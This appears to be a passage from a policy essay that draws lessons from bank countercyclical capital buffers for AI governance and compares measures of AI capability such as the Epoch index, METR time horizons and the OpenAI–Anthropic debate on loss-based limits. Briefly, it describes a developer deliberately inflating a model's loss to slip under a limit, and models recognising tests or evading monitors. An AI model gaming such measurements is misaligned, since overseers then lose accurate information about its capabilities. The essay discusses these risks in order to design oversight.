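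Neel Kashkari, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, has repeatedly called for activating the buffer. The simplest argument for this is that an authority can't release a buffer it has never built. In Aikman and colleagues' comparison, the United States was also among the countries whose buffer rates were furthest below what their risk indicators implied.

Others think the tool is unnecessary or unworkable. American Banker's *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work* proposes scrapping it. Rocha's 2018 article *At the Fed, increasing talk of activating countercyclical capital buffer* reported that experts disagreed about whether stress tests already served the same purpose. In a stress test, the regulator estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession and checks that it has enough capital to survive. If the imagined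 recession includes a collapse in house prices after a boom, a countercyclical buffer could require banks to hold capital against the same risk twice.

Regulators could avoid double counting without giving up the buffer. Suppose a stress test leads to an extra requirement of 3%, of which one percentage point covers losses from a credit boom. The regulator could reduce that requirement to 2% and set a countercyclical buffer of 1%. Banks would need the same capital in ordinary times, but the regulator could release one percentage point of it in a crisis. Miettinen and Nier also accept that authorities might offset a new buffer where stress tests already cover the same risks.

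For much of the 2010s, the Federal Reserve's rate of zero matched the Basel formula. The formula would have set a rate of 1.66% in early 2004 and the maximum of 2.5% by the end of 2006, but the American credit-to-GDP gap turned negative after the crisis and stayed negative for years.

### Why authorities wait

Inaction bias is the tendency to postpone a precaution because its burdens are immediate and visible while its benefits are distant and uncertain. If a country's banks have €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, a 1% buffer requires €4 billion of capital, and bankers will complain about it the same week. If a crisis comes five years later, the buffer lets banks make some loans they would otherwise have refused. Nobody can identify those loans, and the official who raised the buffer may have left. If no crisis comes, the buffer looks like a mistake. Most alarms are false even with a good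 indicator, so an official who acts on every one will usually appear to have been wrong.

Miettinen and Nier note that banks and politicians can oppose requests for more capital, and that the buffer's original design required the authority to present evidence of excessive credit before it could act. Some places wrote this requirement into law. Hong Kong amended its law in 2023 so that excessive credit growth was no longer a precondition for a positive buffer rate.

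A vague mandate makes it easier for authorities to wait. In *Financial Stability Committees and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020), an earlier version of their study, Edge and Liang argue that the many weak committees are consistent with "symbolic political delegation", in which politicians set up a body to show concern about financial risk but don't give it the means to do anything unpopular. If 34 committees can only hold discussions, an outsider who thinks the buffer is too low may struggle to find anyone responsible.

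The credit gap gave policymakers a defensible reason not to act. The boom before 2008 pulled up the trend, and the later fall in credit left the credit-to-GDP ratio far below it. Suppose credit has fallen to 150% of GDP while the trend stands at 175%, a gap of −25 points. Even if the ratio then gains three points a year on the trend, the gap takes nine years to reach +2 points, the formula's threshold for a buffer. Miettinen and Nier report that policymakers felt unable to act while the gap was so negative, although many of them were also watching other indicators.

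Some authorities that kept a low buffer acted in other ways. Aikman and colleagues counted 34 times between 2008 and 2019 that countries introduced or tightened housing measures, such as limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. Ten of the 15 countries they studied used such measures. Some authorities may have judged that restricting risky mortgages was better than asking banks for more capital against every kind of loan.

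Authorities found it much easier to release buffers than to raise them. When the pandemic began, most authorities with a buffer released all of it, and only six kept part of it. Economists had worried that supervisors who wanted to protect depositors would resist a release, but Miettinen and Nier found no sign of such resistance. In March 2020 the emergency was obvious, banks welcomed the relief, and nobody had to prove that trouble was coming.

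### A buffer for ordinary times

Many authorities have responded by setting the buffer above zero in normal times, at a "positive neutral" rate, instead of waiting for evidence of a boom. Britain did this first. The table gives the targets and starting dates that the Basel Committee listed in November 2024.

| Target | Jurisdictions and starting dates |
|---|---|
| 2% | Sweden (June 2023), Britain (July 2023), Netherlands (May 2024), Poland (September 2026) |
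| 1.5% | Ireland (June 2024) |
| 1% | Czech Republic (May 2019), Estonia (December 2022), Australia (January 2023), Lithuania (October 2023), Hong Kong (April 2024), Cyprus (June 2024), Slovenia (January 2025), Latvia (June 2025), Hungary (July 2025), South Africa (January 2026, then only a proposal), Spain (October 2026) |
| 0.5% | Greece (October 2026, after 0.25% from October 2025) |

The ECB/ESRB report also counts 17 adopters, but not the same ones. It covers only the European Economic Area and includes countries that activate the buffer early without naming a target, as Denmark and Norway do.

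The main reason for the change is that shocks can arrive without a credit boom. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU and again in the pandemic, and it could not have built one in anticipation of either event. Authorities may also recognise a boom too late. A country that needs a 2% buffer and already has 1% has only half of it left to build, and banks can raise the money gradually out of their profits.

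The Basel Committee has supported the voluntary use of neutral buffer rates since 2022, but takes no position on whether they are better than other tools. The ECB and the ESRB are more favourable and want banks to hold more capital that authorities can release.

Miettinen and Nier add a political argument. With a positive default, the authority can build a buffer without first having to prove that credit is excessive. Authorities are also less tempted to take desperate measures in a crisis. During the pandemic, some countries without a buffer relaxed their rules on how banks report bad loans, which can hide losses. For countries with little data or few staff, they suggest a very simple version, with one fixed rate in normal times and zero in periods of serious stress.

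Authorities have used past losses and stress tests to set the size of the buffer when they had no credit gap to base it on. The Dutch central bank set its 2% rate partly in proportion to the €12 billion that Dutch banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016. The Bank of England has estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. That is well above the Basel formula's maximum of 2.5%.

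Banks often argue that higher requirements reduce lending, though Miettinen and Nier think the cost is low if the increase is gradual and banks are profitable. Most of the European authorities that have not adopted a neutral rate worry about overlap with the systemic risk buffer, a separate EU requirement that can also protect against sudden shocks. Italy has chosen to use that buffer instead. Some authorities also think EU law is unclear on whether they may raise the countercyclical buffer without signs of excessive credit.

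A neutral rate doesn't remove the need for judgement either, because someone still has to decide when conditions are normal enough to start building the buffer. European countries define this differently, and they also disagree about how high the buffer should go in a boom. A country that would have raised its buffer from zero to 2% might, with a neutral rate of 1%, still stop at 2%, or it might add the two and go to 3%. Most European adopters expect to stop at the same peak as before, so their neutral rates affect when banks build the buffer more than how much they eventually need.

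Authorities still use indicators to decide whether to raise the buffer above the neutral rate, but many no longer rely on them to decide when to start building it.

### Starting an AI scheme above zero

An AI authority would have even more reason to begin this way, because it could not test its index against past crises. It could keep a fixed set of safeguards, such as Mehta's floor of 1,000 weighted test hours for the most dangerous systems, and use the index only to add to them.

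An authority could not release most AI safeguards in a crisis, so the case for an AI floor depends on how hard it is to recognise danger in time. The costs also differ, because a profitable bank can build its buffer by paying smaller dividends for a few years, while a developer that must test for longer may lose customers to a rival.

The bank record also counts against relying on guided discretion alone. European authorities had to explain their decisions, yet the rates they set bore almost no relation to the published guide. An AI law could make tightening the default. If the index passed a published threshold, the stricter safeguards would apply automatically after, say, 30 days, unless the authority voted to block them and gave its reasons. Officials who wanted to hold back would have to put their names to the decision, and developers would direct their lobbying at a vote that outsiders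 could see.

Such a rule needs a body with the power to vote and enforce the result. Mehta's voluntary pilot would be closer to the 34 committees that could only meet and discuss.

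## Natural experiments on raising and releasing bank buffers

Authorities raise the countercyclical capital buffer in booms, when lending is growing anyway, and cut it in crises, when lending is falling, so comparing lending before and after a change reveals little about the buffer's effect. If lending grows by 8% in the year after an increase, it might have grown by 8% or by 12% without it. Economists therefore use natural experiments, in which a rule affects some banks more than others for reasons that have little to do with how much they wanted to lend. The results provide stronger evidence that the buffer offers protection in a slump than that it slows a boom.

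### Separating a rule from the boom around it

Suppose a firm borrows the same amount from two banks. A new rule makes Bank A set aside 1% of its assets and Bank B only 0.2%, because the banks hold different kinds of loans. Before the rule, both banks were increasing their loans to the firm by 6% a year. Afterwards, Bank A's loan grows by 3% a year and Bank B's by 7%. A boom or a change in the firm's prospects would affect both loans, so the 4-point gap is a reasonable estimate of the effect of requiring Bank A to set aside an extra 0.8 percentage points. Researchers check that no such gap existed before the rule.

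The effect on the firm is much smaller, since its total borrowing still grows by 5% instead of 6%. Some of Bank B's increase may be business that Bank A turned away. A study that compares only banks can therefore find a large effect even when the effect on firms' total borrowing is small.

### Spain's dynamic provisions

Spain had a countercyclical rule ten years before Basel III. From the third quarter of 2000, its banks had to make dynamic provisions, deducting money from profits in good years to cover loan losses in bad ones. Ordinary provisions cover loans that have already gone bad, so they are small in a boom and rise sharply in a slump. The Spanish formula added to them the difference between the bank's average provisions over the lending cycle and its current ones.

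Suppose the average is 0.6% of loans. A bank with €10 billion of loans that needs only 0.1% for bad loans this year puts the other 0.5%, or €50 million, into a fund. If bad loans later require 1.1%, it takes €50 million out. The real formula also has a component that rises with new lending. The fund works much like capital because it belongs to the shareholders until losses use it up.

In *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) studied the rule using the Bank of Spain's credit register, which records almost every business loan above €6,000. Their data run from 1999 to 2010 and cover more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks each year. They compared loans to the same firm from banks that the rule affected differently. Banks might have changed their lending in anticipation of the rule, so the researchers calculated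 each bank's new requirement from the loans it held at the end of 1998.

Banks with larger new requirements cut their lending to a given firm more than other banks did, and the gap appeared only after the rule began. But three quarters later firms' total credit had not discernibly fallen, because they had found other lenders. The rule had no measurable effect on firms' assets, employment or survival. Spain's credit boom continued until 2008, and in the boom's last few years the Basel formula would have given the maximum buffer.

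During the crisis, firms could no longer switch banks so easily. Banks that entered it with larger funds cut credit less. For each extra 1% of a bank's assets held in the fund at the end of 2007, credit to its borrowers grew by about 10 percentage points more, their employment grew by 2.7 points more, and they were 1 point more likely to survive. A new applicant's chance of getting a loan was 9.4 points higher. Jiménez and colleagues' published version (2017) reports similar effects on credit (9 points) and survival (1 point) but a larger one on employment (6 points).

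Spain also released its buffer in late 2008, when the authorities lowered the minimum size of the fund from 33% to 10% of the losses they estimated to be latent in a bank's loans. This most helped banks close to the old minimum. Credit to those banks' borrowers grew by about 6 percentage points more than credit to other firms, and the borrowers' assets grew by 0.7 percentage points more. Small firms and firms with little capital benefited most, which Jiménez and colleagues consider consistent with weak banks gambling on risky borrowers to save themselves.

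The main doubt is whether banks with large funds were different in other ways. The size of the fund depended on the kinds of loans a bank made and how many had gone bad, and a cautious bank might have kept lending in the crisis anyway. The researchers compared loans to the same firm from different banks, which deals with differences between borrowers, and controlled for many characteristics of the banks. The results for employment and survival are less secure because each firm has only one workforce, so the researchers had to compare different firms and adjust for the characteristics they could measure. The employment estimate also more than doubled between versions, which is another reason not to rely on its exact size.

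### Lending that moved elsewhere

Switzerland activated its buffer in February 2013 for housing loans only. According to *Effects of Macroprudential Policies on Bank Lending and Credit Risks*, the authorities kept their deliberations confidential and banks could not foresee the decision. This helps researchers because banks had little chance to adjust beforehand.

*The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending* (Auer, Matyunina and Ongena, 2022) compares Swiss banks by how many mortgages they held. Banks more affected by the buffer increased their commercial lending faster. In the 2016 version, the increase went particularly to small firms, which also paid higher interest rates and fees.

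The buffer probably had this effect because it made mortgages more expensive to fund than other loans, so a business loan that had been as profitable as a mortgage now earned more. This could still be a good outcome if the mortgage market was the main danger, but the capital requirement was meant to make the banks safer, and loans to small firms have their own risks. Banks with many mortgages might also have been expanding into business lending already, although the researchers found no link between the shift and conditions in regional housing markets.

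Lending can also move to companies that the rule does not cover. The best measurement of this uses British data from 1998 to 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each British bank and each British subsidiary of a foreign bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets. Foreign banks' branches in Britain followed their home countries' rules, which usually required 8%.

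The FSA based its decisions mainly on how a bank was organised and how well its internal systems worked. It paid little attention to lending growth, and supervisors did not have to include a bank's asset growth in their decision files. This was poor supervision, as an inquiry into the failure of Northern Rock later found, but it made the changes in requirements useful to economists, since an increase prompted by weak reporting procedures is unlikely to reflect the bank's lending plans.

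Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, examined 132 changes in these requirements. They adjusted for loan demand using employment in the industries each bank lent to. When a bank's requirement rose by 1 percentage point, its lending growth fell by a cumulative 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Loans that would otherwise have grown by 10% over the year would have grown by only about 2% to 4%. The banks met the higher requirements by shrinking or slowing their lending rather than by raising new capital.

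Foreign branches filled part of the gap. When regulated banks' lending growth fell by 1 point because of tighter requirements, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3 points. The branches were much smaller, so the researchers scaled this response by size:

3.0 × (£0.63 billion ÷ £9.5 billion) × (173 branches ÷ 104 regulated banks) ≈ 33%

The two amounts are the average lending of a branch and of a regulated bank. Increased lending by the branches therefore offset about a third of the reduction, even though their total lending was only about 11% of the regulated banks'. The researchers consider this a lower limit because it excludes loans from abroad and borrowing on bond markets. Preliminary results also suggested that the offset was larger when a foreign group owned both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch, since it could move loans from one to the other.

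These figures seem to show that lending was restrained much more than in Spain. One reason may be that dynamic provisions only made banks cover losses earlier, whereas the FSA raised the requirement itself. Another is that the British study did not measure how much credit borrowers received in total. Aiyar and colleagues also warn that a bank may react more strongly when only its own requirement rises than when every bank's does, because it is then at a disadvantage to its competitors. A buffer that applies to all banks could therefore have a smaller effect.

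Studies of the whole economy capture more of the leakage, but they are less able to separate the rule's effect from everything else happening in the economy. Meeks (2017), in *Capital regulation and the macroeconomy*, found that higher British requirements reduced lending to both firms and households. An estimate published by VoxEU suggests the effect fades. When banks' ratio of capital to assets rose by an extra 0.15 points, quarterly lending growth was 0.25 points lower after two quarters, but there was no clear effect on GDP. Companies may have sold bonds instead of borrowing from banks.

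A bank can also keep a loan and pass on the risk by buying a credit default swap, whose seller promises to compensate the bank if the borrower defaults. The bank then needs less capital for that loan. Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Banks and capital requirements*, compared how the same bank hedged loans to similar companies in countries with different buffer rates. They found that a 1-point increase in the buffer reduced the uninsured share of a loan by about 53 percentage points, so a bank that had left 80% of a loan uninsured would leave about 27% uninsured.

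The data cover large loans that several banks make together, so the result may not hold for small companies, few of which have swaps written on them. Buying protection makes a bank safer, but it makes the financial system safer only if the sellers can bear the losses.

### The releases of March 2020

The pandemic provided a test of what happens when authorities release a buffer, because the shock came from outside the banking system and only some countries had a buffer to release. But governments also guaranteed loans, and central banks cut interest rates or bought bonds, so lending could have held up without the release.

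Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig (2023), in *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply*, compared European banks with different exposures to the buffer. In the first quarter of 2020, banks with higher buffers reduced their lending more. This difference disappeared from the second quarter, after regulators released the buffers. The release raised the average bank's lending by about 5.6% of its total assets relative to banks without this relief. Most of the increase was in mortgages, and it was larger at banks with little capital.

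This is a very large response, given that the buffer available to release averaged only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets across the EU at the end of 2019, according to the ECB/ESRB report. Countries that had built a buffer may also have had healthier economies or stronger housing markets, which could account for part of the difference. In *The impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on credit*, Bedayo and Galán studied both the build-up and the release at 170 banks in 25 EU countries. They also found significant effects on lending, but these depended heavily on how much capital a bank had.

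A release can also make interest rate cuts more effective. *Analyse de la synergie entre relâchement du CCyB et assouplissement monétaire* (2024), a Banque de France working paper, compared countries that released the buffer with countries that did not. Interest rates on business loans fell by an extra 0.18 percentage points in the countries that released it for every percentage point that central banks cut their rates.

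The British evidence comes from mortgages, which the government's loan guarantees did not cover. *Useful, usable, and used?* (Mathur, Naylor and Rajan, 2023) draws on records of all new British mortgages in 2019 and 2020. The Bank of England's buffer cut applied only to lending in Britain, so banks that lent mostly there got more relief than banks that lent largely abroad. Banks with more relief charged lower interest rates and made larger loans than other banks in the same area and quarter. They were also more willing to lend to risky borrowers.

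Banks that lend mainly in Britain could have had other reasons to protect their mortgage business, such as keeping local customers. The two groups had moved in parallel before the pandemic, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The effect was also mostly on loan terms rather than the number of loans.

### Formal cuts and permission to dip in

Most bank buffers are standing buffers, which regulators do not lower in a crisis, so a bank that draws on one still faces the usual payout limits. At the end of 2019, standing and releasable buffers totaled 4.0% of EU banks' risk-weighted assets, and the countercyclical buffer made up less than a tenth of that.

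The difference between the two kinds can be used to test whether banks are willing to use their standing buffers. If they were, a formal cut would change nothing, because they could already have used the capital. Mathur and colleagues therefore looked at surplus capital, the amount a bank holds above its minimum requirement and all its buffers. The table shows average surplus capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

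| Banks | Surplus, end of 2019 | Surplus, end of 2020 | Increase in the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small surplus before the pandemic | 1.3 | 2.6 | 100% |
| Large surplus before the pandemic | 5.4 | 7.1 | 31% |
| Little relief from the release | 5.4 | 7.4 | 37% |
| Much relief from the release | 5.2 | 5.8 | 12% |

Banks close to their buffers doubled their surplus during a severe recession, partly by charging more for mortgages and making smaller loans. This was the opposite of what the buffers were meant to achieve. Banks that got a lot of relief from the formal cut had less need to protect themselves, and their surplus grew by 1.3 percentage points less than that of banks with little relief, after adjustment for other differences.

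The same reluctance affected business loans in the euro area. Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues found in *Caution* that banks with little room above their buffers cut lending to companies. The cuts were deeper at banks whose customers had large unused credit lines. The affected companies could not fully replace the lost credit, and they reduced their workforces.

Besides the payout limits, banks worried that investors or rating agencies would see using a buffer as a sign of weakness, as an ECB analysis (2021) and Jones (2021) report. A formal cut in the buffer requirement applies to every bank at once, so a bank that uses the freed capital reveals less about its own condition. Mathur and colleagues conclude in *Creditable capital* (2023), a revised version of their study, that relief works best when it addresses supervisors, regulations and market signals together.

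The Bank of England also tried persuasion. After cutting the countercyclical buffer, it told banks to use their other buffers too, and published estimates showing that an individual bank gained little by refusing to lend. If all banks refused, unemployment and bankruptcies would rise, and the resulting losses could cut the banking system's capital ratio by up to 0.8 percentage points. Banks near their buffers still held back on lending. Victoria Saporta of the Bank of England noted in *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers* that formal releases supported lending even at banks not close to their standing buffers.

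Banks may also hesitate to use released capital if they expect the authority to make them rebuild the buffer soon. The ECB/ESRB report therefore advises authorities to explain in advance how they will rebuild it. Denmark has both released and rebuilt its buffer, but one country's experience cannot show how much the prospect of rebuilding affected its banks.

### Which findings carry over to AI

The evidence that buffers help in a crisis is stronger than the evidence that they restrain a boom. This matters less for bank regulators, who built the buffer mainly for crises, than for AI governance. The benefits in Spain and in 2020 came from a stock of capital, so they carry over at most to AI reserves such as testers' time that a developer has booked but not used. For such reserves, the 2020 evidence favours formally lowering the requirement over just telling developers that they may fall short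 of it.

Many AI safeguards could be useful without slowing development. For example, requiring a person to approve every change that a coding agent makes to a live system can prevent an accident on the first day, even if research continues at full speed. Whether it does depends on how well people check the changes, which we can't learn from loan data.

The evidence on leakage is more relevant because it concerns how companies and customers respond to a rule that covers only part of a market. Spanish firms replaced their lost credit within nine months, and customers of an AI developer could switch to a rival faster if the two models were similar. British branches with a ninth of the regulated banks' lending made up for a third of the reduction. The exact fraction will not carry over to AI, but the finding suggests that even a small group of developers outside a rule could weaken its effect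 considerably.

The Swiss shift from mortgages to business loans points to a weakness in Mehta's design, which at first covers only systems that developers use internally. If its limits on internal agents became strict, a developer might shift effort to products for outside customers. As with credit default swaps, a developer might also reduce its own measured exposure by hiring a contractor to run a risky agent, without making the agent any safer. A rule that applied to the system regardless of who ran it would be harder to avoid this way.

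Economists could measure the effects of Spain's rule because it happened to affect 175 banks to different degrees. There are too few frontier developers for a similar comparison to reveal much, but each may run hundreds of internal agents. An AI authority could require human approval for a random half of a developer's coding agents for three months, then compare how often the two halves caused serious errors. The authority would know whether the approvals made much difference before requiring them across the sector.

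## Measurements of race intensity, capability jumps and deployment breadth

An AI authority needs a measure that signals a boom early enough to leave time to tighten safeguards. Later data should not change the measure much, and it should mean the same thing at every developer, be hard to manipulate and have a demonstrated link to harm. The best measures of AI capability meet some of these conditions. Measures of race intensity and deployment breadth are cruder, and nobody has shown that any of them predicts serious harm.

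### One score from many tests

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. It stops being informative once the best models get almost everything right, so a long-running measure has to link old benchmarks to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this with a statistical model like those that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

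1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and Model B scores 50% on a hard one. If a third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 40% on the hard one, its results show how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty, and therefore how far apart A and B are in ability. Epoch AI launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks.

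The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. By late 2026 the highest score had reached 174, according to the visualisation studio Globaia. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Outsiders can test every released model in the same way, so the index's scores are comparable across developers. They are also fairly stable. The scores of leading models mostly changed by about a point between Epoch's December 2025 and September 2026 versions, though this was enough for GPT-5.2 to overtake Gemini 3 Pro, which had been two points ahead. The uncertainty within a single version is larger. The 90% range for Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress at the recent rate.

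Changes of pace show up slowly in the index. Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to date an acceleration to April 2024, and its 90% range for the date still ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Doing this for dozens of benchmarks is expensive, but many of them test coding or mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI warned that progress on tasks without such checks may not have accelerated in the same way.

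### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in human working time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%, which is the model's time horizon. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, half of the eight-hour tasks and 20% of the 30-hour tasks has a time horizon of eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

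Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

Hours are easier to explain than index points, but the estimates become noisy when models can complete tasks longer than those in the test set. Most tasks in METR's original measure took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that range covers 13 months of progress, so an authority could not have told whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

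Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. A trigger based on growth in time horizons could have gone off partly because of the new tasks.

Success on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. His benchmark-based estimate for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and about 9 minutes in Google's, which makes it 133 and 177 times the internal figures. The exact ratios depend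 on how Naam converted index scores into hours for the benchmark estimate, and the companies' internal work may include tasks that nobody could complete as described.

METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Whether this matters for safeguards depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer network has a checkable result, so time horizons may be a better guide to hacking ability than to a model's judgement about which research to pursue.

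### Why training compute misleads

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so compute can be measured against a threshold earlier than the finished model can be tested. But when algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train this year would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year. It would then fall below a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ but be just as dangerous.

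Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly an eighth as much. On the September 2026 version of the index, Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. However, the range for GPT-5 extends to 2 × 10²⁶, so it may have been above the threshold too.

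Outside estimates can also be systematically wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He also disclosed that public estimates had typically been too high. Mehta's index uses "effective" compute, which is meant to account for better algorithms, but this requires estimating how much better they are.

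### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pretraining loss captures better algorithms as well as more compute because it measures the result of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers then give it text that it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

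loss = average of −ln *p*

If the model gave one token a probability of 90% and the next token 10%, its average loss over the two is (0.11 + 2.30) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.20. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 3.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.3 equally likely tokens.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

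| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped quickly in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that this pattern was partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

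Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence. He did not know which abilities would appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and thought developers might not be testing for them. He also expected current auditing methods to get worse and models to become better at recognising tests.

He proposed a set of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before answering. Developers would then agree on the next limit. He also wanted them to agree on how to evaluate such models and challenge the safety arguments for them before first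 use.

Unlike the Basel formula, a common limit involves no trend. It compares capability with the state of monitoring, so even slow, steady growth in capability will eventually reach it. Developers who reach the limit have to improve safeguards before going further, whereas in a buffer scheme they might only have to wait for a quiet period.

This would require a measure that is comparable across developers, and loss is not yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models predict the same passage with a total loss of 104. If one developer divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second developer. Dividing by the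 number of characters instead would solve this, and people at OpenAI replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

The choice of test text also matters. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff have called the company's internal code its best test material because it is not publicly available. But rivals can't test their models on that code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They also think a limit would need an outside referee, which Pachocki's post does not specify.

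A developer could also make a model's loss look worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. If 0.5% of tokens contain a Z and the model gives each a probability of one in a billion, this adds about 0.10 to its loss. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then appear to be at 0.78, well short of reaching a limit set at 0.70. Auditors would catch this by reading the training code, or by retraining the model briefly to restore what the developer had hidden. Subtler versions would be harder to find, and some changes to training could raise the loss for legitimate reasons.

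### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve, from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Readers can compare the curve's shape with that of OpenAI's, but not its height, because each company uses its own data and units. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considered it an inadequate basis for a limit.

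His main reason was reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
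| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

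A limit could also change what developers do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's warning that developers would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. A developer whose methods improved enough during a nine-month pause at 0.70 could go straight to 0.64 when the limit moved, skipping the intermediate models that would have given others time to adapt.

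Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but would base limits on three other measures:

- a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The plan fits with a separate proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days after training their most advanced internal models before using them for AI research.

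Kaplan is right on the main point, since the OpenAI figures alone show that a limit on loss is not enough. But Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties and asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit as an incomplete first standard, preferably with a restriction on algorithmic progress.

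Kaplan's measures have weaknesses too. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version of the index as a mix of internal and external benchmarks, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce it. The estimate of AI's contribution to research is even harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

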